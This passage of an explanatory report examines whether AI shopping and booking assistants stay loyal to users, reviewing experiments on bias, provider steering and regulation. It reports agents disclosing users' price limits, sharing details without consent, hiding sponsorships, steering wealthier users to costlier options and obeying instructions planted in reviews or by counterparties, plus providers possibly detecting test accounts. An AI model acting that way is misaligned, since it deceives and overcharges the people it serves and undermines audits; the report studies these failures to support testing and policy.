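- **Candour:** tell the user truthfully what happened, including that a cheaper plan was available.
- **Diligence:** ask for a supervisor if the first employee refuses to lower the price.

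The assistant itself owes none of an agent's legal duties, because agency is a relationship between two legal persons who both agree to it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls AI agents "fundamentally software" and recommends using those duties as design goals instead of applying them directly.

The provider is a legal person, so it could accept the duties by contract. But the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading models and found none that expressly accept a duty of loyalty. In an issue brief, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, argues that the law should impose this duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that turns it into an agent.

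Computer scientists have long studied how to make an agent do what its user wants and no more. They have paid much less attention to loyalty, according to Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). Most of the experiments that measure loyalty date from 2026.

### Bias the model learned

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recommend different things to rich and poor users who make the same request. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. Depending on the version of the test, the agent could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's email. It then recommended five of 200 options with fixed prices, without being told to consider wealth.

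In 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category that gave usable results. The table shows the gap between the average prices recommended to wealthy and poor users, for three of the models with full access to the profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
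| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

Some of this may be good service, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations left anyone worse off. However, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by only $51 for poor ones.

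The results in the last column are harder to defend. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. The other two models came much closer to following the request, so the most serious failure occurred mainly in one older model. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed.

Hiding the profile didn't solve the problem, because the agents could infer wealth from email. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two messages, it picked the two about money in 97% of runs, and the gap in flight prices was $175. When it could open the whole inbox, the gap fell to $91. Hiding the user's job sometimes widened the gap. For Claude Opus 4.8, the insurance gap grew from $284 to $317. Hiding the financial information removed most of the gap.

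A maximum price in dollars also worked well, nearly closing the gap for most of the capable models. So in the overnight example, "at most $80" protects the user better than "something cheap". The overnight limit on the inbox search also helps, because it keeps bank statements away from the model.

The test used only two levels of wealth and single requests, with no long-term memory, and it included none of Meta's models. An assistant that has read a user's email for a year may show a larger or smaller effect.

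Earlier shopping agents had cruder biases. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels in 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product. By their estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the saving was small.

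Newer models have replaced these, but the results still show testers that an update can change what an assistant buys, even if the products and the user's wishes stay the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

Sellers can also exploit a shopping agent's learned bias. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents, and a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments.

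### Pressure from platforms and counterparties

Liu's SovereignPA-Bench also tested how pressure changed what the 17 open models bought, using 192 booking situations, each in a plain version and nine altered ones. The user's standing rule was to take the cheapest option that met their requirements. When a planted review contained an instruction to book a particular overpriced option, the share of runs in which the models booked it rose from 12% to 33%.

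Ordinary sales tactics had much less effect. Labelling the overpriced option "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" raised its share from 11% to 12%, and a scarcity banner with a countdown raised it to 14%. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop even avoided products with a sponsored tag. Liu's agents may have resisted because they had a clear rule and could see every price, though a real shop might not show them all.

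The benchmark also tested how the agents handled consent and changes of mind:

- The user had asked to approve certain details before the agent shared them. In 22% of the plain runs, the agent submitted one without asking.
- In some runs the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted the agent to check before booking. The agent asked in only 46% of them.
- When the user added a requirement partway through, 54% of runs ended with the right booking. The agents actually succeeded more often than in the plain runs, but only because the new requirement left a single suitable option.
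- When the user wanted to cancel a service and had ruled out retention offers in advance, no agent accepted an offer or a pause in 1,343 obstructed cancellations. Without that sentence, agents did so 168 times, nearly always with the same three models.

So a user who wants to leave a phone company should write "cancel, and don't accept any offer to stay".

Many failures had nothing to do with pressure. In the plain version, 14% of runs ended with the cheapest option even though it didn't meet the user's requirement, and 9% ended with an upgrade nobody had asked for. Liu also hid labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields from two of the models, which raised their success rates by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

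The bargaining benchmark shows a similar pattern. Liu tested seven versions of each of 252 situations, one with a cooperative counterparty and six in which the counterparty used a different tactic each time. A run counted as faithful if the agent reached an acceptable deal, or walked away when none existed, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Across the 17 models, the share of faithful runs ranged from 6% to 75%.

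| Counterparty's behaviour | Average faithful success | Change from cooperative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 38% | – |
| False deadline | 37% | 0 |
| Invented policy or legal limit | 38% | +1 |
| Pretext for personal information | 35% | −3 |
| Low opening offer, slow concessions | 30% | −7 |
| False claim that the offer is final | 29% | −9 |
| Planted instruction | 25% | −12 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches between the columns.)

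Even with a cooperative counterparty, the average model failed more often than it succeeded. When an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final, agents escalated the complaint in only 56% of runs, although they always could. Not escalating is a failure of diligence, and the user would probably never learn of it.

A completed deal is also poor evidence of loyalty. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, often because the agent had revealed the user's limit. After a user tightened the limit during the negotiation, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit. Liu tested a limited range of models, so the comparison between tactics is probably a better guide to current assistants than the failure rates.

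### Instructions from the provider

A provider can also steer an assistant through a private system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged, but did not order, each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

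Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. As in *Et Tu, Brute?*, recommendations varied with users' apparent wealth. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

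Some models also failed to disclose the conflict of interest. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. So a model that usually recommends the cheaper flight can still leave the user unaware of a sponsorship when it recommends a sponsored flight instead.

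*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. In a harsher test, the system prompt promoted payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described money troubles. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

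A user could give the assistant a standing instruction to include the comparison table with the morning report. But the model writes the table, and a provider determined to steer the user could tell the model to leave options out. Maier and colleagues tested the table only against a mild instruction.

These results show that a provider could redirect many purchases with a few sentences of instructions, without retraining the model. Commissions and advertising are among the commercial reasons to do so. The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so their results are not evidence that Meta or OpenAI gives Muse or dots any such instruction.

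### Would slow, hidden steering work?

A provider that wanted to avoid attention might nudge its users gently for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. They first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

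The eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive scale detected a slight shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The researchers measured that effect straight after the conversation, so some of it would probably have faded. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 40% of the initial effect was gone three weeks later.

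Hidden persuasion had few chances to work because the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. In the hidden group, 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The brief mentions were also only weakly persuasive. People whose ordinary conversations offered more openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion, but their views changed no more than other participants' views. Participants in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

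Steering a user's purchases is easier in some ways than steering their politics. A user who asks for a dishwasher pump has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening. Few people have settled opinions about pumps. An assistant that buys overnight within agreed limits makes the choice itself, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

An experiment with real products supports this concern. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants tried to name the promoted books. Each participant's score was the share of the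 books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
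| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hidden steering was less effective than open persuasion here too, but in one sitting it still raised the sponsored books' share to twice what chance would produce. The labels barely helped, so disclosure may not protect people who choose by talking with an assistant.

The stakes were low, however. Most participants preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had chosen, and they might have thought harder about a two-year phone contract. The study also didn't follow anyone for months, so it can't show whether customers would eventually notice and leave, as some might, judging by the reactions in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that a provider would struggle to change its users' politics quietly, but could quite easily change which of several similar products they buy.

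### Why one recommendation reveals so little

Suppose a faithful assistant would choose a pump from one of the provider's partner shops 20% of the time, because those pumps are sometimes the best, and a biased assistant would do so 40% of the time. If a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is biased and then sees it choose a partner's pump, that probability rises to (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 18%. The choice is weak evidence of bias, and the assistant's explanation adds little because a biased assistant can also give true reasons.

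The user can't judge the recommendation properly from a single answer, because it doesn't show what the assistant would have chosen without the partnership, for a poorer customer, or with the products in a different order.

Checking the recommendation against the conversation may not help either. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shop to examine steering through the assistant's questions. Suppose the partner's pump arrives fastest but has a short warranty. The assistant asks how soon the user needs the pump and never asks about the warranty. The user answers honestly, and the assistant recommends the pump that best fits the answer. The part of the software that makes the final choice can be neutral and needs no information about the sponsorship.

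### Testing loyalty from outside

Unlike a single user, a researcher can give the same errand to many test accounts and change one thing at a time. What to change depends on the suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same | Experiments that did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned bias | The user's apparent wealth, or the order of the products | The request, the products and the instructions | Priyanshu and colleagues; Allouah and colleagues |
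| Pressure from a platform or counterparty | A label, form, review or bargaining tactic | The user, the model and the best available choice | Liu |
| Provider's instructions | The system prompt | The model, the user and the products | Wu and colleagues; Maier and colleagues |

The last row is the hardest to apply to a commercial product, because outsiders can't edit its system prompt. If the provider also sells access to the model, a tester can give the same errand to the model alone and to the full assistant. If only the full assistant consistently favours partner shops, that would suggest the provider's prompt or software is the cause, though differences in memory or tools could also explain it.

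The tester has to record the whole task, including the questions the assistant asks, the options it examines, what it discloses and what it reports to the user. Otherwise the tester would miss selective questioning and false reports. The tester also has to repeat the tests after every update.

Large biases are easy to find this way. A tester needs about 80 runs of each version to distinguish a 40% rate of partner purchases from a 20% rate, using the usual 5% significance level and accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the bias. Distinguishing 22% from 20% takes about 6,500 runs of each, and the tester would have to repeat them for each kind of product. A provider with millions of customers could profit from a bias that small.

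Errors can also come from the tester's own software, which often uses a second model to classify thousands of answers. Maier and colleagues at first gave one such model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blank classifications, and the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7% of the time instead of roughly 65%. Researchers should therefore publish the code and raw answers from loyalty tests along with the scores.

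Testers also have to decide what counts as disloyal. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, provides a legal standard based on duties that a company has written into a contract, including loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. Testers then check the agent against those duties in scenarios that others can inspect and rerun. A failure is evidence of a broken commitment, which is easier to act on than a general complaint about bias. Until consumer terms include such duties, testers have to supply their own standard, which the provider can dispute.

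Finally, a provider could recognise the test accounts and treat them better than real customers. New accounts with no history are easy to spot, so testers would need realistic inboxes and months of memory, or volunteers willing to share their assistants' records. Remote attestation could help with a sealed assistant. If the public log showed that testers and customers were running the same software and system prompt, the provider couldn't secretly give testers a more faithful version. Testers would still have to check that the shared version had no rule for recognising them.

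## What would make companies build a faithful assistant?

Loyalty tests can expose a biased assistant after its release, but whether a company builds a loyal one depends largely on who pays for it, and assistants are expensive to run. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other long-term assets in the third quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with negative free cash flow. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Zuckerberg told analysts in October that the company would try to make money from Muse sooner than it normally does with a new product, partly because of computing costs.

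### Subscriptions, advertising, data and other products

A subscriber pays the same fee whichever dishwasher pump the assistant buys, so a subscription gives the provider no reason to prefer one shop. But the provider earns more if the assistant compares three shops instead of 30, because each page it reads adds to the provider's computing bill while the fee stays the same. Dots come only with paid plans, but Meta expects most Muse users to stay on the free tier, so it needs another source of income for them.

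Advertising rewards a provider for holding people's attention and learning what they are about to buy. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the free tier as supported by advertising and reports that ads were earning $1 billion a year, at an annualized rate, by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* reports that the rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion around Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last.

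OpenAI keeps the software that selects ads separate from the software that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*. This should make it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer. But the ad software still reads the conversation, and a language model interprets it to propose suitable ads. A company that earns money from such ads has a reason not to seal its assistant, because sealing it would cut the ad software off from the conversation unless the company moved that software inside the seal.

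Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI, its general chatbot, to choose ads and posts on its apps since December 16, 2025, though not in every country. It exempts Muse, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that Meta could revoke that promise. Meta's advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it has a strong incentive to do so. Ordinary ads suit an overnight assistant badly because the user is asleep and won't see them. A company that wants to influence what the assistant buys would do better to pay for a place among the assistant's options.

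A provider that trains on people's data has a reason to collect as much as possible and keep it for a long time. Records of real errands are especially useful because they include users' corrections. If a user tells the assistant that a pump doesn't fit, the provider learns something it couldn't easily get from public web pages. Users also benefit if the next model makes fewer mistakes. Meta may use what people send to its models unless they opt out, and that default brings in far more data than asking each person to volunteer.

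A company can also profit from an assistant that supports its other products. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it can offer private AI as a reason to buy an iPhone and has less need to profit from what people ask. But an assistant meant to keep people buying a device also gives the company a reason to make it work badly with rival hardware. Meta is bringing Muse to its AI glasses and has built connectors for Instagram and Facebook, so Muse may also help keep people using those products.

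### How a commission changes the recommendation

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Such a fee can reward the provider for steering users to a more expensive shop. Suppose the user's dishwasher is beyond repair. One shop sells a suitable new machine for $400 and pays no commission. Another sells the same machine for $430 and pays the provider 5%, or $21.50. If the assistant steers the user to the second shop, the user pays $30 more and the provider earns more than it would from one month of a $20 subscription.

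How strongly the commission tempts the provider depends on which shops pay it and how they calculate it.

| Who pays the provider | Provider earns if the user pays $400 | Provider earns if the user pays $430 | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the more expensive shop, at 5% | $0 | $21.50 | $21.50 |
| Both shops, at 5% | $20 | $21.50 | $1.50 |
| Both shops, $10 an order | $10 | $10 | $0 |

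If every shop pays the same percentage commission, the provider gains little by choosing a more expensive shop. But it still has a reason to recommend a new dishwasher over a repair, since 5% of a $74 pump is only $3.70. A fixed fee per order removes that reason, but the provider still earns nothing if the assistant finds that the old pump only needs cleaning.

A provider that steers its users risks losing them. Suppose a subscriber would otherwise stay for two more years and pay $480. If steering one purchase earns the provider an extra $21.50, it is profitable as long as the chance that the user notices and leaves is below 21.50 ÷ 480, or about 4.5%. The provider keeps only part of the $480 as profit, which raises that threshold, but it would also lose commissions on the user's later purchases, which lowers it. The experiments on promoted e-books suggest that many people wouldn't notice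 the steering.

Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within six weeks and that a quarter of them used it daily. He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more than that. If Meta took 5% of each $200 purchase, a user would have to make 30 purchases a year, worth $6,000, for Meta to earn $300. A target like that gives Meta a reason to have Muse suggest things the user had not planned to buy.

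The provider's shopping rules can also favour some sellers without payment. Profound, whose software tracks how AI agents treat brands, says it obtained Muse's shopping instructions on September 25. According to Neely (2026), in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery*, the instructions limit Muse to checking three stores on the open web, require its top five products to come from well-known merchants and exclude listings priced far below normal. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, adds that people can buy a product inside the chat only if it is in Meta's own catalogue.

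These rules have innocent explanations. Unusually cheap listings are often scams, and checking each extra store uses Meta's computing time. Profound also warns that Meta may have changed the file since. Still, the cheapest genuine dishwasher pump may come from a small parts dealer that Muse never checks, and the user would have no way of knowing. Large shops can also narrow the choice, because even a perfectly loyal assistant can only pick the best item on the list it receives. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that shoppers cannot see how it ranks them.

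### Would people pay for privacy they cannot check?

A company could try to avoid these conflicts by charging more for a private and loyal assistant. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain why this can fail. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay the full price of a good one.

Suppose a user would pay an extra $6 a month for an assistant whose provider cannot read their data, and preventing that access costs the provider $4 a month per user. The provider should be able to sell this at a profit. But if the user thinks only half of the companies making this claim are telling the truth, the claim is worth only $3 to them. An honest company then loses money on every customer and may give up, which leaves a larger share of false claims and further lowers what users will pay.

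Wheeler and colleagues provide some evidence on what people want. In their survey on delegation, each respondent rated nine tasks on five-point scales for how much of the task they would hand over, how much they trusted an AI agent with it and how worried they were about their data. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust went with about 0.47 points more willingness to delegate. An extra point of privacy concern went with practically no change (0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043).

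This doesn't prove that people are indifferent to privacy. The analysis adjusted for trust, but worries about privacy may reduce delegation by reducing trust. The respondents had all used AI before, and most viewed it favourably. The survey never offered a choice between a private assistant and a cheaper, less private one, so it can't show what people would pay for privacy. Among people willing to make a one-off payment for a task, those with greater privacy concerns offered more, about 8% for each point of concern.

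The median respondent would pay $5 a month to automate one task, and the answer was zero in about 30% of cases. Since an assistant does many tasks, some people would presumably pay $20 for all of them. But a company that wants hundreds of millions of users will find it hard to charge them all, and free users have to bring in money some other way.

Companies compete on privacy claims, evidently because they expect customers to care. Meta announced a version of Muse whose data it says it won't be able to read, Apple publishes its server software, and Confer sells privacy as its main feature. But more than 10 million people set up Muse while Meta could still technically read their data, so either the promise of a private version was enough for them or they didn't need that promise. Osmonbekov suggests that Muse's fluffy, rosy-cheeked mascot may have helped people warm to the idea of an agent.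 If people delegate to an assistant because they trust it, a company can gain that trust much more cheaply with a friendly character than by building a system it can't read.

People who have not signed up may be more demanding. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. A more trustworthy provider could try to win them over, although some may fear mistakes more than surveillance.

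### How memory makes it hard to leave

After a year, an assistant may have learned which dishwasher the user owns, which doctor they prefer, and that they include delivery in a price limit. A new assistant would have to learn all this from scratch, making mistakes along the way. If the user values that lost time and trouble at $200, the provider could steer six purchases, each at a $30 loss to the user, before switching became worthwhile, even if the user noticed every one. Lock-in therefore weakens the main penalty for disloyalty, which is that customers leave.

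To move to another provider, a user would need more than a copy of old chats:

- The memories should come in a documented format that another assistant can read. Each entry should keep its date, its source and any label marking it as untrusted.
- The standing rules, spending limits and scheduled tasks should come with them. The new harness also has to be able to enforce the rules.
- Passwords and access tokens should stay behind. The user should connect each account again, which also gives them a chance to drop permissions they no longer need.
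- The old provider should delete its copy and revoke its own access, after the user has checked that the transfer worked.

James's export showed that users can already take much of this material out of Muse, but no other assistant is designed to read Muse's files. Anthropic offers a simpler method for switching chatbots. The user asks the old chatbot to write out what it remembers, then pastes the answer into Claude. This works even when the competing companies don't cooperate, but the old chatbot may leave things out.

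The GDPR gives people in Europe the right to get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent to another company where that is technically possible. European regulators count records of a person's activity as data the person provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. An assistant's most useful memories are often conclusions, such as "prefers morning appointments", so a law on assistants would have to include them explicitly.

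Easy export is also a security risk, because a thief who gets into the account could take everything in one request. A check on another device and a delay of a day or two would reduce the risk without much harm to people who want to leave.

### What happens to the data when a company fails

Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users' conversations were among its most valuable assets. Some were with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

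Character.AI users had reason to think that nobody would sell their chats. The privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." When people asked the chatbot, it called the conversation a "safe, confidential space", according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). But the department found the policy as a whole ambiguous and thought it allowed the company to sell at least some chats.

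In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, agreed to buy Character.AI for $10 million. The deal depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again, and the seller's privacy promises ended once the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and the contract set no privacy limits on the buyer, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Forty-two attorneys general objected and said the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

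American bankruptcy courts can approve a sale that conflicts with the company's privacy policy, but they must first hear from an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge ordered such a review in this case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep the service running and receive adults' chats so that those users can keep using their accounts, but will not receive minors' accounts or data. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but lists no binding limits on what it may do with the chats. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

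The company now excludes minors' data, apparently because of the objections. Courts can also wait for a buyer that offers better terms. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it and agreed to keep its privacy policy. But in both cases, users had to rely on officials and a judge to protect them after the company had run out of money.

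If a personal assistant's provider fails, the damage could be greater, because a buyer might take over working connections to email and bank accounts as well as old conversations. The provider should therefore have to revoke every access token before a sale and give users time to export or delete their stored memories. If only the user holds the encryption key, the buyer cannot read the files, whatever the court decides.

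### Independent audits

Audits could help buyers tell true privacy claims from false ones. The auditors of WhatsApp's sealed system found serious flaws that no ordinary user could have detected. Auditors with access to a provider's accounts could also check who pays it commissions.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may go easy on them to get hired again. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. In one group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their pollution readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

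A regulator could assign auditors to assistants in the same way. The auditors would have to return often, because a provider can change its assistant's shopping instructions in minutes, much faster than a factory can change its equipment. A public log of software versions would show when another audit was due.

### A legal duty of loyalty for providers

Stanford HAI and others want the law to impose a duty of loyalty, which would require providers to put users' interests first. With a general duty like this, lawmakers don't have to predict every trick. A rule against hidden commissions would not cover an assistant that asks selective questions or checks only partner shops, but a duty of loyalty could.

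In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to other legal scholars' proposal that social media companies owe their users a similar duty of loyalty. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a company funded by advertising makes money by using its users' data. Khan and Pozen argued that such a duty would either conflict with that business or become so weak that it changed little, while making the company look more trustworthy than it was.

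The objection is weaker for assistants than for social networks, because people hire an assistant to act for them and a provider can charge for that service. But it still applies to a free assistant funded by commissions. A workable law would probably combine the general duty with specific rules, such as a ban on providers telling sellers a user's price limit. It would also have to stop providers from avoiding the duty through a consent box in the terms of service.

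### Liability for losses

Providers would have more reason to prevent the losses their assistants cause if they had to pay for them. A provider can test its model and fix a flaw for millions of people at once, while each user can do little more than read the morning report. The provider's terms may now limit its liability to about the price of a year's subscription.

Ordinary compensation would deter mistakes better than it would deter steering. If one user in 50 discovers the $30 overcharge and gets the money back, the provider pays an average of 60 cents for each sale that earned it $21.50. The penalty would have to be about $1,075 for each proven case to cancel the gain. Class actions or fixed statutory damages could make the penalty that large, provided the terms of service don't force users to bring their claims one at a time.

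Strict liability could also make assistants less useful. A provider that has to pay for every wrong pump may make its assistant ask for approval at every step, which would defeat the purpose of an assistant that works overnight. Small providers might be unable to afford insurance. It would be better to hold providers fully liable for disloyalty and for exceeding clear limits, and to treat honest mistakes about vague requests more leniently.

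### Banning hidden commissions

A ban on hidden commissions would directly address cases like the $430 dishwasher, and investigators could enforce it by tracing the payments. Disclosure alone is a weaker remedy, because labels barely helped in the e-book experiment.

Britain went further with financial advice. Since the end of 2012, it has banned advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers, so clients pay them directly. Critics say the ban has left people with small savings unable to afford advice. A complete ban on commissions for assistants could similarly end some free tiers, which would most hurt people who cannot pay $20 a month.

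A milder rule could keep the free tiers and remove most of the incentive to favour shops that pay more. Providers could take commissions only if every paying shop paid the same fixed amount per order, and the assistant would have to give equal consideration to shops that paid nothing. Companies would look for ways around this, such as charging shops for a place in a catalogue or favouring their own products. The rule would therefore have to cover any payment or benefit that affects which options the assistant considers.

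### Non-profit and open-source assistants

A non-profit has no shareholders who gain when an assistant picks the more expensive dishwasher. Open-source software lets outsiders read the assistant's shopping rules, and if the assistant's memory is stored on the user's computer, the developers can't withhold it or sell it in a bankruptcy. People can already combine OpenClaw with Muse Glimmer in this way.

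Money is the main obstacle. Someone has to train the models, fix security flaws and pay for computing, and donations rarely cover these costs. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from Google in return for making Google its default search engine. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and now sells advertising. Muse Glimmer exists because Meta paid to train it, and Meta could stop releasing such models. Open code also doesn't remove biases that a model learned in training.

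A non-profit could have a large effect without training a model. It could maintain an open harness and a common memory format, while users paid for whichever company's model they preferred. The harness would determine which shops the assistant searched and what the model learned about the user. A user who suspected one model of bias could switch to another without losing the assistant's memories.

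## Will websites and platforms let a user's assistant in?

Even a loyal assistant can't buy a dishwasher pump from a shop that refuses to deal with it, and in the autumn of 2026 many companies began refusing assistants. American law mostly lets companies decide whether to allow them. European law gives users stronger rights to their data, but outside banking it rarely entitles their software to act for them.

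### Three ways in, and who can close them

An assistant can reach a service through an official interface, a browser signed in as the user, or a protocol made for agents.

The company that runs an official interface decides who may connect, what they may do and what it costs. Yelp, for example, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026), which summarises The Verge's reporting.

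An agent that works through a browser needs no such agreement, because it loads the same pages the user would see. But the website can try to detect it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual clues, which include how the browser identifies itself, the reputation of its internet address and clicking faster than a person could. An assistant running in the cloud is easier to detect than one running at home because its traffic comes from a data centre. Many websites leave detection to a security company such as Cloudflare, whose settings can shut an agent out of thousands of sites.

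Some of these blocks are accidental. Websites may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk (Parvez, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, 2026). Checks meant to confirm that a visitor is human have stopped agents even at Walmart, which works with Meta, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

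Agent protocols work only on websites that adopt them. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* recommends WebMCP, which lets a website define tasks that an agent can call directly, such as booking a slot. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler step, a file listing what agents may do on the site, but developers can choose whether their agents obey it. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are developing an open standard for dealings between agents and businesses. Even where a website adopts a protocol, whoever keeps the list of approved agents could leave out a small developer.

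If the clinic has only an ordinary booking page, the assistant can book only through a browser, and a new bot check at 2 am stops it from finishing.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots of each page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

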